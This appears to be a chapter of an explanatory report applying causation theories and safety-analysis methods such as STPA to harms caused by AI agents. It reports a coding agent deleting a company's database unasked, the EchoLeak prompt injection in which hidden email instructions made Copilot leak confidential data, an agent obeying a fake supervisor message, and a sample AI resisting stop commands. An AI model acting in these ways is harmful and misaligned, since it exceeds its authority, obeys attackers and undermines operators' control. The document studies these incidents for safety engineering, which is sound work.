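- every condition in *S*, including *c*, was actually present;
- *S* was sufficient for *e*;
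- *S* without *c* was not sufficient for *e*.

For the merged fires, let *S* contain the first fire, the house, the fuel between them, the oxygen and the lack of rain. *S* is enough to destroy the house, but not without the first fire. The second fire isn't in *S*, so it cannot make the first one redundant. The same reasoning works for the second fire, so both fires count as causes.

It is difficult to say when a set of conditions is "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. Poisoned tea and a person who drinks it look sufficient for a death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and she was not. Halpern is unconvinced, because anyone who drinks that tea will end up dead whether or not they are alive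 when the poison acts.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, offers a definition of sufficiency that can settle the matter. He writes causal laws as equations, and counts a set as sufficient for an effect only if the equation yields that effect whatever values one gives to all the other variables. A suitable equation for Pamela is

death = shot OR (poisoned AND alive when the poison acts).

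Poisoning alone is then insufficient, because the equation gives no death when the other two variables are set to "no". Poisoning and being alive would together be sufficient, but Pamela wasn't alive at that point. David's shot is sufficient whatever values the other variables take.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also use equations, but they define causes by what would happen if someone changed a variable. Their causal model *M* consists of variables and an equation for each one, and a context *u* fixes the background conditions. The notation [*X* ← *x*′] means that someone sets *X* to *x*′, overriding its equation. (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context.

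*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the simplest version. In this version, *X* = *x*, where *X* may be one or more variables, is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

1. Both occurred: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ.
2. There is a set of variables *W*, whose actual values are *w*, and another value *x*′ for *X*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.
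3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the main test. An investigator changes the suspected cause, holds some other variables at their actual values, and checks whether the effect goes away. If no variables need to be held fixed, this is the but-for test, so any individual factor that passes the but-for test also counts as a cause under this definition.

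In the bottle example, the model needs a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. If that variable is frozen at its actual value, "no", and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Freezing variables at their actual values never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. A model without the variable for Billy's hit doesn't distinguish the two throws. Halpern compares such a model to a trial in which nobody has presented evidence of which bullet killed the victim.

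With two merged fires, the definition is stricter than the NESS test. The second fire is held at its actual value, so it still burns, and removing only the first does not prevent the harm. Only the two fires together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Under earlier versions of the definition, each fire counted as a cause because the other could be assumed absent. Halpern sees some merit in the stricter result, since it distinguishes a harm that required both factors from one that either factor alone would have produced.

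The earlier 2001 and 2005 versions both had counterexamples. The 2001 version implied that loading a gun that nobody fired could be a cause of a prisoner's death from someone else's shot. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that this one is useful.

The definition also assumes that no variable influences itself through other variables. It can still handle the two booksellers whose prices drove each other up. The usual method is to give each day's price its own variable, so that Monday's price affects Tuesday's and no price affects an earlier one.

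### PocketOS in four variables

A model of the PocketOS deletion needs at least four yes-or-no variables, each equal to 1 on the day:

- *A*: the agent sends the deletion command;
- *T*: the token has authority over storage;
- *N*: no confirmation step stands in the way;
- *B*: the backups sit on the same volume as the live data.

The harm *H* is the loss of both the live data and the backups, and its equation is *H* = *A* ∧ *T* ∧ *N* ∧ *B*, where ∧ means "and".

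"Loss" here must mean that PocketOS could no longer access either. Railway later recovered the data, so if *H* meant permanent loss, it would equal 0 and every factor would fail Halpern's first condition.

| What changes | *A* | *T* | *N* | *B* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent leaves the volume alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The token covers only web domains | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
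| A confirmation step blocks the command | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The backups sit elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four factors passes the but-for test, so each is a cause under Halpern's definition, with no variables held fixed. Each is also a cause under the NESS test, because the only sufficient set contains all four factors and would stop being sufficient if any one were removed. The tests give no reason to prefer any of the four causes over the others.

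People can still disagree about the model. An agent that went looking for a token might also have answered a confirmation prompt. If it would have, *N* drops out of the equation and the missing confirmation step was not a cause. *B* drops out if the harm is defined as the loss of the live data alone. Whether *T* was a cause depends on what one substitutes for the token, since some narrower tokens would still have allowed the deletion.

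Halpern makes the same point about alternatives with Wright's pollution case. One firm discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first firm could only open or shut a valve, releasing 15 units or none, the second firm's discharge made no difference and was not a cause. If the first firm could have released 4 units, the second firm's 13 was a cause under the 2005 definition. An investigator who calls a token "too broad" should therefore say which narrower token was available.

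Analysts can also add variables to the causal model. *Empty Pockets*, The Daily WTF's commentary on the incident, criticises PocketOS for storing the token in its code. That would be a fifth factor, and it also passes the but-for test, since the agent had to find a token before it could use one. The credential mismatch that prompted the agent to act would be a sixth. Halpern sees an advantage in how the definition turns such disputes into disputes about the model, where people can at least see what they disagree about.

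### Degrees of responsibility

If every factor is a cause, some might still be more of a cause than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility as

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. A factor that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters have to switch before any single vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has degree 1.

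Each of the four factors at PocketOS was decisive as things stood, so each has *k* = 0 and a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 4 because they are not shares of a total.

The measure would be more informative if PocketOS had required a review. Suppose two reviewers saw the agent's command and both approved it. The result then depends on the rule they worked under.

| Rule | Command goes through if | *k* | Each reviewer's degree |
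|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can veto | both approve | 0 | 1 |
| One approval is enough | at least one approves | 1 | 1/2 |

Under the veto rule, each approval was decisive because either reviewer alone could have stopped the command. If one approval was enough, both reviewers would have had to object to stop it. The agent's command and the other three factors have degree 1 under both rules.

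If any one of ten reviewers can approve a command and all ten do, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/10. A firm could therefore reduce each reviewer's responsibility by adding more reviewers, even though each new one gives a bad command another chance of being approved.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also criticises the measure because it doesn't consider every combination of people who could have prevented the outcome. Suppose a command goes through if a senior reviewer or both of two juniors approve it, and all three approve. To stop it, the senior and at least one junior would have had to object. The measure gives each of the three a degree of 1/2, although no combination of objections works without the senior. The paper proposes a value that takes every such combination into account. It is based on the Shapley value, which averages a member's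 contribution over all the orders in which a group could form. In this example, it gives the senior 2/3 and each junior 1/6. Experiments that Halpern cites suggest that people's judgements also depend on how many ways a person could become decisive.

Chockler and Halpern point out that the degree of responsibility can measure how well a system tolerates faults, and this may be its best use. Here the outcome is that the data was safe before the deletion. If PocketOS had had all four protections (a cautious agent, a narrow token, a confirmation step and separate backups), three would have had to fail before the fourth became decisive, so each would have had degree 1/4. With one protection gone, each remaining one would have had degree 1/3, and with two gone, 1/2. By 24 April three were missing, so the agent's caution had degree 1. Someone could have calculated this the day before the deletion,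 when it would have helped more than four equal scores afterwards.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as a person's expected degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible. If Crane had thought there was a one in a hundred chance that the token would reach storage, Crane's degree of blame for storing it would be at most 0.01. Anyone who wanted a higher figure would have to argue that Crane should have thought this more likely.

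### Normality and the newest part

People asked what caused a harm seldom list every contributing factor. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that people tend to pick the factor that departs from a norm. In a 2008 experiment, Knobe and Fraser described a university department where assistants were allowed to take pens from the receptionist and professors were not. An assistant and a professor each took one, and the receptionist then had no pen to write down an important message. Participants mostly said that the professor had caused the problem, although the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one.

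*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adds a theory of defaults to repair what Halpern calls a serious defect in the original definition. In a later version, a factor counts as a cause only if the imagined situation without the harm is at least as normal as what really happened. "Normal" in Halpern's account covers what usually happens, what ought to happen, and agreed conventions. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and none of them treats Billy. Any of them could have treated him, but doing so would have been normal only for the doctor assigned to him, so only that doctor's failure counts as a cause.

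This rule can pick out a single factor in the PocketOS case. Immediate deletion through the API, broad tokens and backups on the same volume were all ordinary at Railway. If "normal" means "usual", a world with a narrow token or separate backups is less normal than the actual one. The only unusual factor is the agent deleting a volume unasked, so under this rule it is the only cause.

"Normal" can also mean what good practice requires. Abdelwahab now writes that tokens should be scoped to their tasks and that destructive actions should be reversible. By that standard, the token and the immediate deletion were also abnormal, so both count as causes again.

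The usual-practice standard makes people more likely to blame the newest part of a system. When a hazard has been in place for years without a loss, people stop seeing it as something that could be different. A new component has no such record, and people can easily imagine the system without it because they remember it that way. At PocketOS, the newest part was also the last to act. Wright and Puppe report Schopenhauer's observation that people often call the last change to complete a sufficient set of conditions "the cause", although strictly the whole set is the cause.

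This is an inference from the theory of normality. To test it, an experiment would have to vary how new a component is while keeping its behavior the same. The theory also implies that the bias should fade. Once deletions by coding agents are common enough, people may blame a firm that loses its data this way for having no separate backup.

Hitchcock and Knobe think that picking out the abnormal factor helps people find good places to intervene. A professor who breaks a rule about pens, for example, may well be the right person to speak to. But the habit misleads people when the abnormal factor is hard to change and a routine one is easy to change. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a language model will never guess wrongly about a volume, but an engineer can move a backup in an afternoon.

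### Structural causes

Crane's complaint about the industry as a whole is an example of structural explanation, which refers to incentives, common practices and social conditions. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that understanding a model's output can require this kind of explanation as well as an account of how the model works. Their main case is a racially biased algorithm for allocating healthcare. It used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for how ill they were, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Someone who examined only the model might find that it predicted costs well, but they would have to look at the health system to see why low cost did not mean good health.

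One objection is that structures explain tendencies, not single events. Commercial pressure may explain why many firms leave powerful tokens unsecured, but not why PocketOS lost its database on 24 April, when thousands of other firms under the same pressure lost nothing.

One reply is to add the structure to the model and test it like any other factor. Let *P* = 1 if the industry accepts broad tokens, and suppose that Railway simply followed the industry, so that *T* = *P*. Setting *P* to 0 then gives *H* = 0, so the practice passes the but-for test for this loss. The fact that other firms avoided such a loss does not undermine this result, because a factor can be necessary without being sufficient, just as oxygen is necessary for a fire but does not start one by itself.

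The test has to be applied directly to the practice and the harm. Showing that the practice caused the broad token and that the token caused the harm isn't enough, because when A causes B and B causes C, A does not always cause C. In Halpern's example, Billy has an illness that would not kill him. A doctor treats him on Monday, so another doctor does not treat him on Tuesday, when a second dose would have been fatal. Monday's treatment caused the absence of a second dose, and that absence is a cause of Billy's being alive. But Monday's treatment did not cause him to be alive, since he would have lived without it.

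The assumption that *T* = *P* is also rather strong. Railway could have departed from common practice, in which case the practice only made a broad token more likely. Even without the assumption, one can estimate the probability that the practice caused a particular loss. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 firms lose a database each year where the practice is common, and 2 in 1,000 similar firms do where it is not. If the practice never prevents a loss, 4 of every 6 losses where it is common would not have happened without it. For a firm in that group that lost a database, and about which we know nothing else, the probability that the practice was a but-for cause of the loss is 2/3. This probability applies to a single loss, but estimating it requires comparable firms.

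The objection also treats "why did this happen?" as one question. The agent's command was necessary for the loss at PocketOS on that Friday, but it was almost certainly not necessary for *some* firm to lose a database to an agent that year, and the industry's practice is a much better candidate for the cause of that broader harm. Wright and Puppe's warning about descriptions applies here too, because an investigator could choose the broad description to spare an individual, or the narrow one to spare an industry. Investigators should use the purpose of the inquiry to decide which harm it is about before anyone proposes a cause. The objection does show that a structural explanation cannot replace the account of the event, since someone still has to find the token.

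### The dispute over a single root cause

Many organisations require their investigators to name one root cause. The formal tests don't support this, because they count every factor that made a difference as a cause. Halpern describes a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. A road engineer may point to the sharp curve, a politician to the legal drinking age and a psychologist to the young man's recent break-up. Each has found a real cause that they can do something about. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that singling out one condition from the full set has no scientific basis and depends on the purpose of the person choosing.

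In work on human error from around 1990, Rasmussen observed that an analyst who traces an accident backwards finds no natural end to the chain of causes. The analyst tends to stop at something familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or something with an available remedy. The "root" cause therefore depends on the analyst's experience and tools as much as on the accident. Abdelwahab's statement fits this pattern. Railway's first repair was to extend its dashboard's existing delay to the API. Redesigning how customers create tokens would take longer, and Abdelwahab promised only to look at that again.

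Investigators do have to stop somewhere, as defenders of the root cause argue, because the full set of conditions includes absences as well as events, and the absences are endless. In the PocketOS case, they include the facts that nobody at the company revoked the token that morning and that no power cut interrupted the request. But the need to stop doesn't show that an inquiry should end with a single factor, since an investigator can stop as easily with a list of four.

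A better defence starts from the equation for *H*. Since all four factors were necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented *H*. A firm with limited money might as well pick the factor that is cheapest to remove and call it the root cause.

This argument holds only if the same sequence of events repeats. The customer on Railway's forum who wiped a live database did so with a command inside the database, not with the kind of deletion that Railway had started to delay, so the delay would not have helped. A recent copy of the data held by another company would have helped both customers. Two remedies can therefore look equally effective in the equation for one incident, even if one of them would help in far more of the next ten. The argument also fails where either of two factors would have been enough to cause the harm. If a command needs only one approval and two reviewers approved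 it, retraining one of them would not have stopped it.

Rasmussen's observation suggests that when investigators reach a factor that feels like a satisfying place to stop, they can take the precaution of going at least one step further and finding out why that factor was as it was. They can reasonably end a line of inquiry when nobody in a position to act could have changed the next factor back, or when examining that factor would lead to no new recommendation. At PocketOS, the token was broad partly because of how Railway let customers create tokens, and Railway had built its tools for engineers. Those tools reflected decades of custom in how programmers design interfaces for one another. Neither company could have changed that custom, so an inquiry into the token can stop there.

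## Methods for tracing a harm through a system

Safety engineers have written procedures for finding the causes of accidents since the 1940s. Each procedure is based on an idea of what an accident is, and that idea determines which questions investigators ask and, to a large extent, which factors they report.

### Chains, layers and levels

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down through its possible causes. Analysts join the causes with AND gates, where every cause is necessary, and OR gates, where any one is enough. The equation for the PocketOS loss, *H* = *A* ∧ *T* ∧ *N* ∧ *B*, is a fault tree with a single AND gate.

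If the events at the bottom of a fault tree are independent and engineers know how often each one happens, they can calculate how often to expect the event at the top. Suppose two automatic checks each miss one duplicate payment in ten. An AND gate multiplies the two rates, giving a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance that both checks miss the same duplicate. But if both miss duplicates because they read the same out-of-date record, they will miss the same ones, and the chance is close to 0.1. An analyst can add the shared record to the tree only if they know about it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) groups fault trees with other early methods that treat an incident as a chain of component failures and human errors. An analyst who looks only for failures will miss a harm that arises while every component works as designed.

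The psychologist James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Reason separated active failures, such as an operator's slip, from latent conditions, such as a poor design that may sit in a system for years. At PocketOS, the agent's command was the active failure and the token with too much access was a latent condition. The model encouraged investigators to look for causes beyond the last person to act, but it doesn't identify the weaknesses in a particular system or show how one defence affects another. If a firm adds a second reviewer, for instance, the first may read less carefully.

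The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's layers into a checklist for aviation accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists its four levels as organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and unsafe acts. Because every investigator uses the same categories, an airline or an air force can count how often each one appears across hundreds of accidents. But investigators can easily leave out a factor that has no category, or force it into the nearest one. The original checklist also covers nothing beyond the organisation, so it would have no natural place for a supplier such as Railway.

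To make an AcciMap, an investigator writes the relevant decisions on a diagram of Rasmussen's levels, from government down to the work itself, and draws arrows to show which influenced which. Because there is no checklist, the investigator can include a law, a supplier or a budget cut. But two investigators may include quite different things, which makes it hard to combine the results of many accidents. The arrows show only that one decision affected another, so an investigator who wants to know what information failed to pass between the two has to look for that separately.

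### Lost control and ordinary variation

In the early 2000s, Leveson proposed a different model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which defines safety as keeping a system within limits called constraints. In this model, an accident happens when neither people nor technology adequately enforce a constraint, whether or not any part has broken.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of a Tesla that drove into a truck near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 while on Autopilot, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the truck's white side against a bright sky, so neither braked. This account describes a chain of events that ends with a failure to see the truck. The NTSB found that Tesla's design also let drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot in ways the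 company had warned against. A STAMP analyst would start from that finding and ask what should have kept the car out of conditions it could not handle, and who could have imposed such a limit.

According to Dobbe, the controller of a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. Leveson found that accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match the actual process. This model can be a pilot's beliefs, a table in a program, or the text in an AI agent's context.

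Analysts apply STAMP through CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) after a loss and through STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) before any loss. In CAST, they draw the control structure as it existed, showing who or what gave commands to whom and what feedback came back. For each controller, from the operator up to the regulator, they work out what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given the information it had. In STPA, they search the same kind of structure for ways it could go wrong. Both methods describe every relationship as control or feedback. Rismani and colleagues concede that this captures joint decisions and social influence poorly. For example, a hosting company and its customer do not command each other, so an analyst has to decide who counts as the controller of what.

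Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from work that goes well. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then looks for ways everyday variations in several activities could reinforce one another. Hollnagel assumes that people succeed and fail by making the same kinds of adjustment. FRAM would suit the case of the two booksellers, whose programs did the same thing on the worst day as on every other day. A FRAM model takes a long time to build and rarely identifies one thing to fix. An investigator who expects ordinary variation may also be too slow to recognise a plain fault or a negligent decision.

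### STPA on an agent that can issue refunds

An imaginary retailer has a customer-service agent that can look up orders and refund up to £100 without approval. The first step of STPA is to list the losses the retailer wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.

- Loss L1: the retailer pays out money that it does not owe.
- Loss L2: a customer does not get money that the retailer owes.
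- Hazard H1: the refunds on an order add up to more than the customer is owed (leads to L1).
- Hazard H2: an order that qualifies for a refund stays unrefunded past the promised date (leads to L2).

A real analysis would have more entries, such as the exposure of customers' private details. The analysts draw the system boundary around the retailer's staff and software, which the retailer can change, and leave the customer's bank outside it.

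The second step is to draw the control structure.

| Controller | What it does | What it controls | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Writes the refund policy; sets the £100 limit | Agent and supervisors | Weekly totals; complaints |
| Supervisor | Approves or refuses larger refunds | Agent | The agent's summary of the case |
| Agent | Issues refunds; refers cases to a supervisor | Payment system | Order record; acceptance message |
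| Payment system | Sends the money | Transfers to customers' cards | Nightly settlement report |

Customers supply information but have no authority to give instructions. The agent's model of an order consists of the text it has about that order and what it infers from that text.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. This table lists them for "issue a refund".

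| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The agent issues no refund although the customer's return has arrived | H2 |
| Provided when it should not be | The agent refunds an order that an earlier refund already covers | H1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent issues a refund before the warehouse has checked what came back | H1 |
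| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent refunds a three-item return one item at a time and stops after the second | H2 |

Every example includes a context, because issuing a refund is not unsafe in itself. The last kind applies to actions that take time, such as braking. A single payment has no duration, so the analysts use it for a series of payments.

The fourth step is to explain how an unsafe action could happen. For the duplicate refund in the second row, the analysts check each part and each connection in the control loop for problems.

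- The refund policy tells the agent to settle complaints in its first reply and does not mention earlier refunds.
- The customer has two orders, and the agent looks up the wrong one.
- The customer pastes in a message that claims to come from a supervisor, and the agent treats it as an instruction to pay.
- The payment system sends the money, but its acceptance message gets lost, so the agent tries again.
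- The manager sees only weekly totals, in which duplicates do not stand out, so nobody corrects the policy.

In another scenario, an honest customer is refunded twice although no part of the system fails. At 10 a.m. the agent refunds £80 for a broken lamp. The payment system accepts the request and will add the refund to the order record overnight, as its documentation says. At 4 p.m. the customer, who has seen no money arrive, sends an email. A new session of the agent opens, checks the order record as instructed, finds no refund and issues another £80. No supervisor hears of it because both payments are under the limit.

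A tester who showed the agent that order record would pass the agent, since a refund is the right response to what the record contains. But the record is updated overnight, and the agent can act on a second request before then. When staff handled refunds by post and telephone, a second request might have taken days to reach anyone, so an overnight update was soon enough.

The analysts then turn the scenario into a requirement. The payment system could either show pending refunds in the order record at once or refuse any refund that would bring an order's total refunds above what the customer paid. Refusing seems better because it does not depend on the agent reading anything and would also stop the duplicate that follows a lost acceptance message. Either way, the payments team is responsible for the repair, even though the log would show the agent paying twice.

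In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use STPA in a similar way on a calendar agent that resolves scheduling clashes. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in an email to a colleague. Reading a calendar and sending an email are each harmless on their own, and no attacker is involved. Doshi and colleagues propose that separate software check each tool call against written rules before it runs. The software would block some calls, require others, allow others without asking, and refer doubtful ones to the user. In a formal model of the agent, an automatic search found leaks without these rules and none with them. The search covered only runs up to a set length. In a deployed agent, the rules would also depend on somebody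 having labelled the private data correctly.

### Adapting the methods to AI

Before adapting STPA, researchers interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). They also introduced the practitioners to STPA and to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail. Practitioners liked that STPA begins with harms and maps a complicated system. These were first impressions, and no one had to use either method to find a real hazard.

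Rismani and colleagues then wrote PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a version of STPA for machine learning. They developed it by analysing software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give a patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but changes what analysts look for in each.

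- Losses include privacy, creativity and diversity as well as injury and money.
- Boundaries go around the work of collecting data, building a model and using it, because developers can control those activities better than what a model learns.
- The same component can change roles. A sepsis alert that doctors may ignore is feedback, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alert controls them.
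- Analysts look for cases in which retraining or wider use has outpaced the safeguards.

In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable even if a doctor misunderstands the alarm and makes a wrong diagnosis. PHASE would reveal this problem because it treats the doctor's understanding as part of the control structure. The evidence for PHASE is still limited. One researcher led all three analyses, the pilot used graduate students and workshop participants, and none of the systems was an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's data.

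STPA also assumes that an analyst can separate one control action from another. This is difficult with a neural network trained to fly a drone, because the network turns sensor readings directly into movements. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the flight into stages, such as avoiding an obstacle and landing, and tests each stage with wind, sensor noise and delays. These tests can show when the drone becomes unsafe, but the researchers accept that they cannot fully explain why the network acts as it does. A customer-service agent's actions are easier to separate, because each tool call is distinct and named.

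In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer a table of prompts for the fourth step of STPA. Each row connects a characteristic of AI to a way people could lose control of a system. In one sample row, an operator tries to stop an AI system whose goals differ from those its designer intended, and the system obeys only when the command does not interfere with its own goals. A safety engineer can use the table to look up possible causes of a hazard, and a regulator can use it to see what a given characteristic might lead to.

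Another characteristic is that an AI system may process information much faster than the person controlling it. This prompt could lead an analyst towards the duplicate refund, but only by analogy, because the slow part in that case was a record rather than the person. Barrett and colleagues restrict the table to arrangements in which people control a process that contains an AI system. The table therefore covers the manager's control of the refund agent, but not the agent's own control of the payment system or several agents working together. The researchers did not compare their framework with any other.

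AI developers can use all of these methods before anything goes wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that developers state in their safety frameworks which hazard analysis method they use. A company that has no method could have one or two people try STPA on a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks.

Ezell and colleagues' framework is meant for use after an incident. It sorts possible causes into three groups and links each group to the records that could confirm it or rule it out.

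| Factors | Examples | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, the system prompt, faulty code between the model and its tools | System prompt, logs of that code, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | Vague task, excessive tool access, a web page with malicious instructions | User prompts, outside information the agent read, tool permissions, versions, errors and state |
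| Cognitive | Overlooking information, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, carrying out an action wrongly | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps help with all three groups. The researchers use "cognitive" for observable faults in an agent's behaviour, without claiming that an agent has a human-like mind.

Ezell and colleagues' main case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since repaired. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell from public information whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs. To tell which is right, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts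 and the model's reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues warn, however, that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning that led to the action.

For the duplicate refund, the most useful records would be the timestamps of the two sessions and the payment system's documentation. The reasoning trace would show only that the agent checked the record and drew the right conclusion. Investigators also have to request records before they are deleted. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing.

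### Finding the responsible step automatically

Reading the logs of several agents is slow work, and researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the standard form of the problem. Given the log of a failed task, a program has to name the responsible agent and the step at which the decisive error occurred. Let *Z* = 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

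*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that mistake corrected) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the answer.

This is the but-for test applied to the steps of a log, but the result depends on what happens after the correction. Under the formal definition, the later actions are also corrected. Suppose one agent copies a date wrongly at step 2, which affects nothing, and another adds up a bill wrongly at step 7. Correcting step 2 and everything after it also repairs step 7, so under a literal reading of the definition, the harmless error is decisive. If the later steps simply continue from the corrected state, only step 7 is decisive. The people who labelled the logs avoided much of this difficulty by looking for the most serious mistakes, but that required judgement.

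Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They tested three ways of using a language model to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

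Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first map which steps used information from which others, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one case, a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table of films, an assistant overlooked an entry in it, and a later step reported the wrong total. DeFA correctly traced the wrong total to the assistant's step. On Who&When, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. The same underlying model identified the exact step in 17.9% of cases when it read the whole log at once.

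Newer models also do better without such help. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave several of them transcripts from Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the failing step in 52.4% of the short transcripts. The best result on the longer transcripts, which were harder, was 39.3%, from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer transcripts but the right step in only 35.7%. In smaller open models, Zheng and colleagues could often read the failing step from the model's internal activity even when the model answered wrongly, so a wrong answer does not always mean that the model lacks the information.

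Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro. Its creators took successful runs, inserted an error at a chosen step, and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The label therefore comes from an actual intervention, whereas Who&When relied on people's opinions about what would have happened. The table compares exact-step accuracy on inserted and natural failures.

| Test | Kind of failure | System | Exact step found |
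|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | DeFA | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text cases | Inserted | DeFA | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, all 6,257 text cases | Inserted | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | RecordRoute | 27.1% |

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the last two results. Its system compares the wording of the records in a log and picks the one that most resembles known errors. It learns separately from each test's labelled cases, and it beat the other trained systems on both kinds of failure. Part of the gap is due to length, since a Who&When Pro run has about 6 records to choose from on average and a TraceElephant run has about 27.

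Inserted errors may also leave telltale patterns. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs of one agent system in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning would be right 99.7% of the time without any understanding of the failure. Models trained on these labels learned to rely on this cue, and their accuracy fell by up to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. RecordRoute's score on natural failures is therefore a better guide to how it would perform in a real investigation.

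The amount of text a model has to read also matters, because an investigator may have thousands of long logs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result, follows handoffs and repeated details backwards, and gives the model mainly the steps that helped to form the result. On two sets of failures, one with logs averaging 156 steps, it was slightly more accurate than the best alternative tested in each main comparison and used 66% to 90% less text. Having the right records helps more. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites improvements of up to 76.5% when the investigating program has each agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

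All of these tools choose among the agents and steps in a log. At PocketOS, such a tool could have identified the deletion command or the guess that preceded it, but not the token or the backups. With the duplicate refund, it would have to select a mistaken step even though there may not be one. The tools are useful for finding where a person should start reading a long log, but they consider too few possible causes to locate the source of a harm by themselves.

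### Would another analyst find the same thing?

The people who label these logs often disagree. In the work on Who&When, three experts spent about 84 hours in total on labeling, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, measured agreement before its experts discussed their answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the scale, suggested about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. In both projects, the experts then discussed the difficult cases until they agreed on a label, but some may have been persuaded to accept a wrong one.

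We should expect accident investigators to agree less than these experts did. Investigators have neither complete logs nor a short list of possible answers, and they must also decide whom to interview and how far back to go. Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values affect every stage of a hazard analysis, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds each do the analysis separately and then compare results.

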